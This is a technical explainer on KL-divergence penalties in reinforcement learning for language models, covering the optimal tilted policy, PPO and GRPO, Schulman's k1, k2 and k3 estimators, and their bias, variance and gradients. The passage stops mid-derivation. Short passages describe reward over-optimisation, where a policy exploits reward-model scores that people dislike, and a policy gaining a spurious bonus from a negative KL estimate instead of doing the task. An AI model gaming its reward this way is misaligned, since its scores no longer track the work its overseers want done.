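# What a KL penalty constrains in reinforcement learning for language models, and how the estimator changes it

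## The penalty that ties a trained model to its reference

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Many training recipes also apply a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from that of an earlier, frozen model. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

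A language model is itself a probability distribution. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far (a token is a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The product of these probabilities along a response y is the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning such a distribution goes by the name of policy. The score is the reward, R(x, y). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which response people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a program checks whether the answer is right. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the checkpoint from which training starts. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

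E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy, and the coefficient β sets how much extra reward must pay for a given amount of divergence. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this objective to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, taking the penalty over from earlier work on music and dialogue. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026.

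### Two directions of the same divergence

For two distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the sum over all outcomes of P · log(P/Q). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The order of the arguments matters, because the first distribution supplies the weights of the average. Reverse KL, the one in the objective, is KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over the policy's own samples. Forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π), averaged over the reference model's samples. (Some papers swap the two names, among them Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.)

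To illustrate the difference, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after some training the policy gives them 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Answer | π_ref | π | log(π/π_ref) | Share of reverse KL | Share of forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.365 | −0.243 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | −1.204 | −0.108 | 0.361 |
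| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | −2.303 | −0.023 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.234 | 0.348 |

Answer C has lost nine tenths of its probability, but this barely affects the reverse KL because the policy now produces C only once in a hundred samples. Nearly all of the reverse KL comes from A, which the policy has made more likely than the reference did. The forward KL comes mainly from B and C, which the policy has made less likely. If the policy put all its probability on A, the reverse KL would reach only log(1/0.6), or 0.511, while the forward KL would be infinite. A reverse KL penalty therefore strongly discourages the policy from writing things the reference model would rarely write, but only weakly discourages it from dropping things the reference model would write.

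Real responses are sequences, and the divergence between two sequence distributions breaks up along the tokens. The probability of a response is a product, so the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is a sum of one log-ratio per token. Take the average over the policy's samples, and for each position average first over the next token with the preceding text held fixed. That inner average is exactly the KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Hence, as Tang and Munos write it,

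KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(·|y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(·|y₍<t₎)) ]

where y₍<t₎ is the text before token t and the policy itself generates that text. Two things follow. The total grows with length, so a divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. And an early token matters twice, once for its own divergence and again because it decides which later contexts the policy will reach.

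### What the best policy looks like

When the reward is the only objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it does not come from a flawed reward. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, people would not want a model that could produce only the top response.

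The penalty changes the answer, and a few lines of algebra show how. Define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this for R, put the result into the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel. For each prompt, what remains is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating: the reference model is the prior, exp(R/β) plays the part of the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

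Under the formula, a response with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability, and two responses with equal reward keep their relative odds from the reference. In the three-answer case, suppose A is correct and earns a reward of 1, while B and C earn 0. The optimum is about (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) with β = 1 and (0.92, 0.06, 0.02) with β = 0.5. B remains three times as likely as C in both. In the example policy, B is nine times as likely as C, so no value of β makes that policy optimal for this reward. It is best thought of as a policy partway through training, with some drift that the reward does not explain.

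A realistic β can leave the policy only loosely constrained. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles, with the reward model scaled so that its scores on the starting model's output had a standard deviation of 1. At the optimum, one extra standard deviation of reward then multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In practice, training also stops short of the optimum. On a simpler task where they could estimate the reward of π*, their policy's reward was well below it after two million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

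### What the penalty is meant to prevent

The oldest worry is over-optimisation, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two purposes for the penalty. It guards against over-optimisation by keeping the policy near the kind of text that the reward model saw in training, and it preserves exploration and stops the policy settling on one mode. They trained summarisers with a range of penalty coefficients and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted that they were getting better. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

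That experiment shows the danger, but it is weaker evidence that a KL penalty prevents it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested the penalty more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked both scores as they optimised a policy against a proxy. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but does not make the policy better at a given distance. Lambert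 argues in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, so over-optimisation is also less of a concern in RLVR.

Language drift is a more visible failure. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily". Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also describes a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would ordinarily have produced gibberish, but the model stayed fluent and learned to write the sexually explicit text that human raters had been told to mark lowest. Staying close to the reference kept the language natural but had no effect on whether the content was good.

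An earlier paper, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), studied drift in a translation game that rewarded only successful communication. Unconstrained training gave flat, repetitive token distributions. Adding a language model's log-likelihood to the reward reduced the drift somewhat, but meanings still shifted, and the token distribution became much sharper than that of natural language, with too many common function words. The objective above suggests why the distribution sharpened. The negative reverse KL equals the average of log π_ref plus the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its outputs are. A likelihood bonus includes only the first term, so it pulls the policy towards the tokens the reference model rates most likely, without the entropy term to keep the policy spread out.

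*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, any limit on drift can be loosened enough to permit a higher expected reward, and the least possible drift goes to infinity as the reward approaches its maximum, so no setting of the penalty can give both the highest reward and bounded drift.

The remaining reason is forgetting, the loss of skills that the new task does not exercise. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL between the base model and the fine-tuned model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. The relation held for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, with an R² of 0.96 according to Lambert. It looks weaker outside that setting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) checked it across its own models, methods and datasets and found a correlation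 of 0.52, with cases where a larger KL did not go with more forgetting. The evidence also does not match the penalty exactly, because both papers measured the forward KL, from the base model to the trained one, while the objective penalises the reverse KL.

### How a training step works

Responses are discrete samples, so the optimiser cannot differentiate the reward with respect to the text. It uses the policy gradient instead. The expected reward is the sum over responses of π(y)·R(y), the gradient of π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y), and therefore

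∇E[R] = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own samples, so a program can approximate it by drawing responses from the policy. The update then raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward.

The vector ∇log π(y) is the score function, and its average over the policy's samples is zero:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

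Probabilities always sum to one, so raising some must lower others. As a result, the gradient of a sample's log-probability averages to zero when the samples come from the model itself. In the three-answer case, the derivative of the sample's log-probability with respect to the logit of answer A (the raw number behind its probability) is 0.1 when the sample is A and −0.9 when it is B or C. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the samples came from π_ref, which gives A a probability of 0.6, the average would be 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3.

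The identity allows a baseline, a number b subtracted from every reward. As long as b does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it changes the average gradient by b times zero, so the average stays the same. A well-chosen b makes the estimate much less noisy. The difference R − b is the advantage, which is positive for responses better than expected and negative for worse ones.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which makes it safe to take several gradient steps on one batch of samples. For each token, PPO multiplies the advantage by the importance weight π/π_old, where π is the current policy and π_old is the policy that produced the batch. It also computes this product with the weight clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, typically 0.8 to 1.2, and keeps the smaller of the two products. Once a token with positive advantage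 has become 20% more likely, its term contributes no gradient to raise it further. The same applies in reverse to a token with negative advantage that has become 20% less likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.74 for the best KL-penalised alternative and −0.39 for the version with neither. For language models, PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, another network of about the policy's size. The reward typically arrives at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

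*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's value model. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the resulting advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but adds an estimate of the KL directly to the loss instead of the reward, which keeps the penalty out of the advantage calculation. DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model trained on 64 responses per question with β = 0.04, and its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. With a right-or-wrong checker, if a group's responses are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and only the KL term changes the policy on that question.

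### The anchor and the clip

Clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another policy. Clipping compares it with π_old, which the training program replaces after every batch, while the KL penalty compares it with π_ref, which normally stays fixed. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total. In the running example, the policy could move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) in eleven batches without any probability changing by more than a fifth of its value in one batch.

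PPO's clipping is also a KL penalty of a kind, but towards the previous policy, which changes during training. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) show in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty between successive policies, with a coefficient that varies from sample to sample, reproduces the gradient of PPO's clipped objective exactly. Clipping also indirectly affects the total distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues note that it makes this divergence grow much more slowly, though the divergence kept growing throughout their runs without a KL penalty. DeepSeekMath made only one update per batch, so the importance weight was 1 whenever the optimiser computed a gradient. Clipping therefore never took effect, and of the two constraints, only the penalty to the reference influenced training.

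### From the formula to code

No program can compute the KL term as written, because it is a sum over every possible response. For the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the sum has more than 10¹¹² terms. Programmers replace it with a quantity they can calculate from the sampled responses, which requires four decisions.

Programmers who implement the penalty have to choose an estimator, a formula that turns the two models' probabilities for a sampled token into an estimate of the divergence. The common estimators are k1, k2 and k3. Programmers also have to decide whether to put the estimate into the reward as a fixed number, as in PPO-style RLHF, or into the loss, where the software differentiates it, as in GRPO. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) treats estimator and placement as separate choices and finds that some combinations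 do not give the gradient of the reverse KL. When the samples come from an older policy, programmers have to decide whether and how to correct the KL estimate with importance weights. They also have to choose β, either as a constant or as a value the program adjusts during the run.

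## Three ways to measure the distance from samples

The training program computes the probability of each token in a sampled response under both the policy (π) and the reference model (π_ref). The three usual estimators use only the ratio of these probabilities, δ = π_ref/π. When δ is above 1, the token is less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

The program applies an estimator to every token, adds the values along the response and averages over responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* describes this sum as common practice. It works because the divergence between sequences can be split into one term per token. In the three-answer example, a response is a single choice, so the sum has one term.

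### Schulman's three formulas

The three estimators come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. He assumed that a program stores only the log-probability of each sampled outcome, which he considered reasonable when the KL is "just being used as a diagnostic". He wanted an estimator that is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the true value, and has low variance, meaning estimates from single samples stay close to that average.

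The first estimator is simply the log-ratio whose average defines the reverse KL:

k1 = −log δ

k1 is unbiased by definition. But it is negative whenever the reference assigns the sample a higher probability than the policy does, although the divergence itself can never be negative. Positive and negative values largely cancel in the average, which makes k1 noisy.

Squaring removes the sign:

k2 = ½(log δ)²

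This estimate is never negative, but it is biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives its average as half the variance of log δ plus half the squared KL, which generally differs from the KL.

For the third estimator Schulman used a control variate, a quantity with a known average that cancels some of the noise when added to an estimate. The ratio δ provides one, because

E[δ] = Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1

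Since δ − 1 averages to zero, −log δ + λ(δ − 1) is unbiased for every λ. When δ is large, the first term is negative and the second positive, so they partly cancel. The value of λ that minimises the variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman set λ = 1:

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The line δ − 1 is tangent to log δ at δ = 1, and the logarithm curves downward, so log δ never exceeds δ − 1. This means k3 is never negative.

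A series expansion shows why k2 and k3 work well when the two models are close. When u = δ − 1 is small, k1 is roughly −u + u²/2, while k2 and k3 are both roughly u²/2. The −u term averages to zero but causes most of the sample-to-sample variation in k1. Adding δ − 1 to k1 cancels this term and gives k3.

In the three-answer example the estimators take these values:

| Answer | π | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
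|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| B | 0.09 | 3.333 | −1.204 | 0.725 | 1.129 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | −2.303 | 2.651 | 6.697 |
| Average over π | | | 0.234 | 0.166 | 0.234 |
| Variance | | | 0.277 | 0.096 | 0.513 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL of 0.234, while k2 averages 29% below it. But k3 has nearly twice the variance of k1, although Schulman designed it to have less.

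### When k3 is noisier than k1

Schulman tested his formulas on pairs of normal distributions with standard deviation 1, first with means 0.1 apart and then with means 1 apart. The table below compares his results with those for two policies on the three-answer prompt. The early policy, (0.65, 0.27, 0.08), is still close to the reference, and the later one is (0.9, 0.09, 0.01). The table gives each formula's standard deviation as a multiple of the true KL.

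| Case | True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 | Bias of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normals, means 0.1 apart | 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
| Normals, means 1 apart | 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 25% |
| Early policy | 0.006 | 18 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −3% |
| Later policy | 0.234 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 | −29% |

From his two cases Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator", and it still has that reputation. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) says k3 has substantially lower variance than the naive estimate. This is true for the early policy, where k3 has less than 1% of k1's variance. It is false for the later policy, because answer C, which comes up once in a hundred samples, accounts for about four fifths of k3's variance.

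This matters in small batches. A group of 64 responses, the size DeepSeekMath used, has a 53% chance of containing no C. In such groups k3 averages 0.168, well under the true value, and k1 averages 0.259. Although k3 is unbiased, its typical estimate is too low, and the occasional group with two or three Cs gives an estimate that is far too high.

The variance of δ has a name of its own, the chi-square divergence χ²(π_ref‖π), equal to Σ π_ref²/π − 1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that the covariance of k1 and δ − 1 is minus the sum of the two KL divergences. It follows that

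Var(k3) = Var(k1) + χ²(π_ref‖π) − 2[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)]

For the later policy, the variance of k3 is 0.277 + 1.400 − 1.163, or about 0.51. The variance of k3 is below that of k1 only while the chi-square divergence is less than twice the sum of the two KLs. As the policy's probability π for an answer that the reference keeps approaches zero, the chi-square divergence grows in proportion to 1/π, while the forward KL grows only with the logarithm of 1/π, so k3 eventually has the higher variance. A λ of 0.42 would cut the variance to 0.035 in this example, but the estimate could then be negative, and a real program would also have to estimate λ from samples.

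*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two counterexamples to the claim that k3 is strictly better. The first shows that k3 can be biased. If the policy is uniform from 0 to 1 and the reference is uniform from 0 to 2, the KL is log 2, or 0.693, but k3 averages only 0.193. Here δ averages 0.5 instead of 1, because half of the reference's probability lies where the policy never samples. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so this is a limiting case for training.

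Their second counterexample is closer to what happens in practice. For two normal distributions, k3 has infinite variance unless the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. Liu and colleagues took a policy with standard deviation 0.2 and a reference with standard deviation 1, where the true KL is 1.134, and drew 10,000 samples in each of four runs. The mean of k1 was between 1.126 and 1.135. The mean of k3 was too low in every run, between 0.66 and 0.98, and its sample standard deviation ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. With a finite vocabulary, the variance is finite but can be very large. A token with a probability of 10% under the reference and one in a million under the policy adds 10,000 to the chi-square divergence, and most batches will not contain it.

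The problem with k3 is worse when it is computed from the probabilities of whole responses, because the log-ratios add up across tokens and k3 takes the exponential of the total. A response with a log δ of 10 has a k3 of about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which uses whole-response likelihoods, reports that only k2 gave stable training in that setting.

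### Summing over the vocabulary

An estimate from samples has two sources of noise: the text that the policy has written so far, and the token that it picks next. A program can remove the second completely. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary anyway, so at each position the program can calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions,

Σᵥ π(v) · log(π(v)/π_ref(v))

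and add these values along the sampled response. In the three-answer example this returns 0.234 every time, whichever answer the policy gives.

Amini and colleagues analyse this sum as a Rao–Blackwellised version of k1. Rao–Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the sample, here the preceding text. This leaves the overall average unchanged and never increases the variance. The sum is also never negative, because every term is itself a KL divergence. Like k3, it is therefore unbiased and never negative, but k3 has no guarantee that its variance is at most that of k1.

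Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave a KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate had the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.11, or about half the variance. A control variate with a fitted λ did not visibly improve on k1. With λ = 1, which makes it k3, the estimate was 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the spread to rare negative reviews that were likely under the original model, and the error in the mean to numerical instability. However, they computed δ for the whole review, whereas GRPO adds up k3 token by token, so this standard deviation probably overstates the noise in GRPO.

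Lower variance also helped in training. Amini and colleagues ran RLHF five times with each estimator, and the k1 runs varied much more in both reward and KL. They then trained 18 models per estimator with β between 0.01 and 0.1. The Rao–Blackwellised runs produced 76% of the models on the Pareto frontier, where no other model has both higher reward and lower KL. They used a small model on a simple task, so the benefit may not carry over to other settings. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tried the same estimator in a different training method and found no measurable gain to justify the extra complexity.

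The main obstacle to computing the exact sum is memory. For a thousand-token response, k1 needs a thousand log-probabilities from each model, but the exact sum needs fifty million with GPT-2's vocabulary, and more with the larger vocabularies of newer models. verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, has a "full" option in its KL function, but choosing it raises a not-implemented error. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exact sum over the most likely tokens and a sampled estimate for the rest.

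### Clamping and clipping

Many programs limit extreme values instead. This reduces the noise but adds a bias, and the bias depends on where the limit sits.

AlpacaFarm, an open-source RLHF framework, replaces every negative k1 with zero. In the three-answer example, this cuts the variance from 0.277 to 0.015 but raises the average from 0.234 to 0.365. Answers B and C now count as zero, no matter how much the policy has lowered their probability.

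*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) compared this clamped estimate with the alternatives. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with PPO, subtracting the penalty from the reward with β = 0.02, and had other language models judge its answers against those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The trained model won 46.7% of comparisons with plain k1, 47.5% with clamped k1, 47.1% with k2, 49.0% with k3 and 48.2% with no penalty. They also computed the exact KL over the full vocabulary on 28,000 tokens. It rose throughout training under every estimator, faster with k3 or no penalty and most slowly with plain k1, which also had the lowest win rate. The differences in win rate are small, though, and the model was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added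 ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA itself keeps the model close to its starting point.

Other programs clip the log-ratio, log δ, to between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse the trade-off between sampling error and clipping error in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Their bound on the sampling error contains a term 2βτα, where α shrinks as the number of prompts and responses grows. Clipping adds an error of at most β times the average amount by which |log δ| exceeds τ, and more data does not reduce it. A small increase in τ raises the first term at the rate 2βα and lowers the second at the rate β · Pr(|log δ| > τ). The total bound is smallest when these rates are equal, which means clipping a fraction 2α of the responses. With eight responses per prompt and 95% confidence, this fraction is about 13% for 1,000 prompts and 4% for 10,000.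 The rule minimises a worst-case bound for a fixed policy, so it is at best a starting point for choosing τ in training.

verl limits k3 mainly to prevent numerical overflow. The code restricts log δ to between −20 and 20, computes k3, and then caps the result at 10. The first limit rarely matters, but the cap takes effect once a token is about 14 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, or some 60,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The cap therefore mainly affects tokens that the policy has made much less likely, and it understates their contribution. Suppose the policy moves on to (0.9, 0.099, 0.001). The true KL rises to 0.251, but the average of capped k3 falls to 0.166.

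*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) continues the k3 curve as a straight line once the log-ratio passes ±5, so the value keeps growing without exploding or hitting a cap.

### Reading the KL curve

Training software usually plots an estimated KL during a run, and the first thing to check is which KL it plots. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for its TRL library lists two such metrics. "objective/kl" compares the policy with the reference model, while "policy/approxkl_avg" compares successive policies. As with clipping, "policy/approxkl_avg" can stay small while "objective/kl" grows large.

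A limit on the total KL of a response allows less KL per token, on average, as responses get longer. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL to the reference between 0 and 10, and its example settings limit responses to 32 tokens. Ten nats is about 0.3 per token over 32 tokens, but only 0.001 per token over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

The k1 estimate for a single batch can be negative by chance, but a curve that stays negative suggests that the tokens do not come from the distribution whose probabilities the program is using. Hugging Face gives top-k sampling as one cause, where the generator chooses only among the k most likely tokens. In an extreme case, the policy is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the generator always picks the most likely answer, A. Then k1 is always log(0.4/0.6), or −0.405, although the true KL is 0.167. When the penalty is part of the reward, a negative estimate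 becomes a bonus, and the policy can learn to increase that bonus instead of doing the task.

The same fault is harder to notice with k3, because its value here would be 0.095, which is positive and plausible. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* documentation warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 stays non-negative but estimates neither KL. Plotting k1 alongside k3 is an easy check. The two have the same average on correctly sampled tokens, so a lasting gap points to either a sampling mismatch or rare tokens to which the policy now assigns almost no probability.

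Lambert says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, but a rising KL is normal. He shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with β = 0. The KL rises and then fluctuates over about a million episodes while the reward climbs, a pattern he calls healthy. Sun and colleagues found their best win rates at a moderate distance, around 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token.

Even an exact KL measures only the size of the change. If the policy in the running example had instead raised C from 0.1 to 0.354 and reduced A and B in proportion, its KL would also be about 0.23. If A is the correct answer, accuracy rises from 60% to 90% in the original case and falls from 60% to 43% in this one, but the KL curve would look the same.

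## What each estimator does when it is differentiated in the loss

When a program adds the KL estimate to the loss, as in GRPO, the optimiser uses only the estimate's gradient, computed by automatic differentiation, and not its value. Schulman designed his formulas to measure the divergence, and a formula with the correct average can still have a gradient that is wrong on average. The derivations below cover the simplest case, in which the samples come from the current policy and the program takes one gradient step on them.

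### The part that automatic differentiation leaves out

The reverse KL depends on the policy in two ways. The policy's probabilities appear inside the log-ratio, and they also determine how often each response comes up. For an unbiased estimator k, the KL is the sum over responses of π(y)·k(y), and the product rule gives

∇KL = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y)·∇log π(y)]

The first term, the path-wise part, is the change in the estimate when the response stays the same. The second, the score-function part, comes from the change in the probability of drawing that response. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating an estimate in the loss returns only the path-wise part. By the time the program computes the loss, the responses are fixed strings of tokens, so the formula leaves out how the parameters affect how often each response is drawn.

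Differentiating a sampled reward also omits the score-function part of the gradient, but the omission is obvious because the reward is a plain number and its derivative is zero. Programmers therefore use the policy gradient, which is exactly the score-function part. A KL estimate contains π, so differentiating it gives a plausible non-zero vector, and the omission is easier to overlook.

At a single position, the exact sum over the vocabulary avoids the problem because π(v) is an explicit weight in the formula, so the software differentiates it along with the log-ratio. The problem arises when a program replaces the sum with one sampled token.

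### Three estimators, three gradients

All three estimators are functions of the log-ratio t = log(π/π_ref), which equals −log δ. In this notation k1 is t, k2 is ½t², and k3 is e⁻ᵗ − 1 + t. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of t is just ∇log π, and the chain rule gives

∇k = k′(t) · ∇log π

Liu and colleagues compare the estimators by the derivative k′(t), which multiplies the score function. Gradient descent lowers the log-probability of the sampled response when k′(t) is positive and raises it when k′(t) is negative.

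For k1 the multiplier is 1 for every response, so the average gradient is E[∇log π], which is zero. This gradient does not depend on the reference model, so k1 in the loss only adds noise and does not pull the policy towards the reference model at any value of β. The problem would not be visible in a training curve, because the value of k1 still measures the KL correctly.

For k2 the multiplier is log(π/π_ref), and the average gradient is E[log(π/π_ref)·∇log π]. This is the score-function part for k1, and since the path-wise part for k1 is zero, it is also the entire gradient of the reverse KL. So k2 gives the right gradient even though it is a biased estimator, but only because automatic differentiation leaves out the score-function part for k2. Adding that part would give the gradient of the average of k2, which is not the KL.

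For k3 the multiplier is 1 − δ. The 1 averages out as before, which leaves

−E[δ·∇log π] = −Σ π · (π_ref/π) · ∇log π = −Σ π_ref · ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. Weighting by δ turns the average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's.

The whole effect comes from the control variate δ − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show this by restoring his coefficient λ on that term. The estimate stays unbiased for every λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times the forward-KL gradient, so there is no penalty when λ = 0. In the three-answer example, λ = 0.42 minimised the variance, but it would make the penalty less than half as strong as with k3, where λ = 1.

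The next table shows these gradients for the running example, where the reference is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the policy is (0.9, 0.09, 0.01). The "push" is the average change that gradient descent makes to each answer's logit, before scaling by β and the learning rate.

| Answer | k1 multiplier | k2 multiplier | k3 multiplier | k1 push | k2 push | k3 push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.405 | 0.333 | 0 | −0.155 | −0.300 |
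| B | 1 | −1.204 | −2.333 | 0 | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| C | 1 | −2.303 | −9 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.090 |

Both k2 and k3 push A down and the others up, but k3 pushes C up 3.5 times as hard as k2 does. The k3 push is π_ref − π, the same average push that supervised training on answers sampled from the reference model would give.

### Weak on one side, explosive on the other

Liu and colleagues expand log δ around δ = 1 to show that the k3 multiplier is a first-order approximation to the k2 multiplier. The two are close when the policy and the reference give a token similar probabilities, but they diverge quickly as those probabilities become less similar.

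| π/π_ref | k2 multiplier | k3 multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.111 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

On a token that the policy has made more likely, the k3 multiplier stays below 1. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the penalty's weight on that token is therefore below 0.04, so an advantage of 0.1 outweighs it however far the token's probability has risen. Under k2, the two would balance once the token was about 12 times as likely as in the reference. With k3, most of the restraint has to come from tokens that the policy has made less likely.

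On those tokens the k3 multiplier grows in proportion to π_ref/π, but the policy also samples them less often. In the running example, C has a multiplier of −9 and comes up once in a hundred samples. If its probability fell to 0.0001, the multiplier would be −999, but C would come up only once in ten thousand samples. The product of multiplier and probability hardly changes, going from −0.09 to −0.10. For k2 the same product shrinks from −0.023 to −0.0007. On average, then, k3 does much more than k2 to keep an answer from disappearing.

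However, each training step uses a sample of responses, not the average over all of them. At a probability of 0.0001, a group of 64 responses has a 0.6% chance of containing C. Almost every group therefore lacks the large correction, and the rare group that contains C produces a huge gradient. Most programs rescale gradients above a set size, which removes much of the correction. Liu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the k3 multiplier is the chi-square divergence χ²(π_ref‖π), which in the running example is about five times the variance of the k2 multiplier.

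Capping k3, as verl does, prevents the explosion, but a capped value is constant, so its derivative is zero. If the program differentiates the capped estimate, the tokens whose probabilities have fallen furthest below the reference reach the cap and get no pull back towards it.

For programs that need a bounded multiplier, Liu and colleagues suggest π − π_ref, which they trace to the loss for the MiniMax-01 model. It comes from penalising the squared difference between the two distributions and always lies between −1 and 1. But it has little effect on rare answers. In the running example, its average push on C is 0.003, compared with 0.025 for k2 and 0.090 for k3.

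### Two different best policies

With no reward, minimising either divergence leads to the same place, π = π_ref. Once there is a reward, the best policies differ. Under a reverse KL penalty the optimum is the exponential tilt, π_ref·exp(R/β)/Z. For the forward KL, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y)·R(y) + β Σ π_ref(y)·log π(y)

plus a constant, with the probabilities summing to one. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition (unrelated to Schulman's λ) and setting the derivative for each response to zero gives R + β·π_ref/π − λ = 0, and therefore

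π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

Tang and Munos give this solution. λ has to be larger than every reward that a response in the reference model's range can earn, and a simple search finds its value.

To see how far apart the two optima can be, suppose only C has a reward of 1 and β is 0.05. For the forward KL, λ is then 1.0052.

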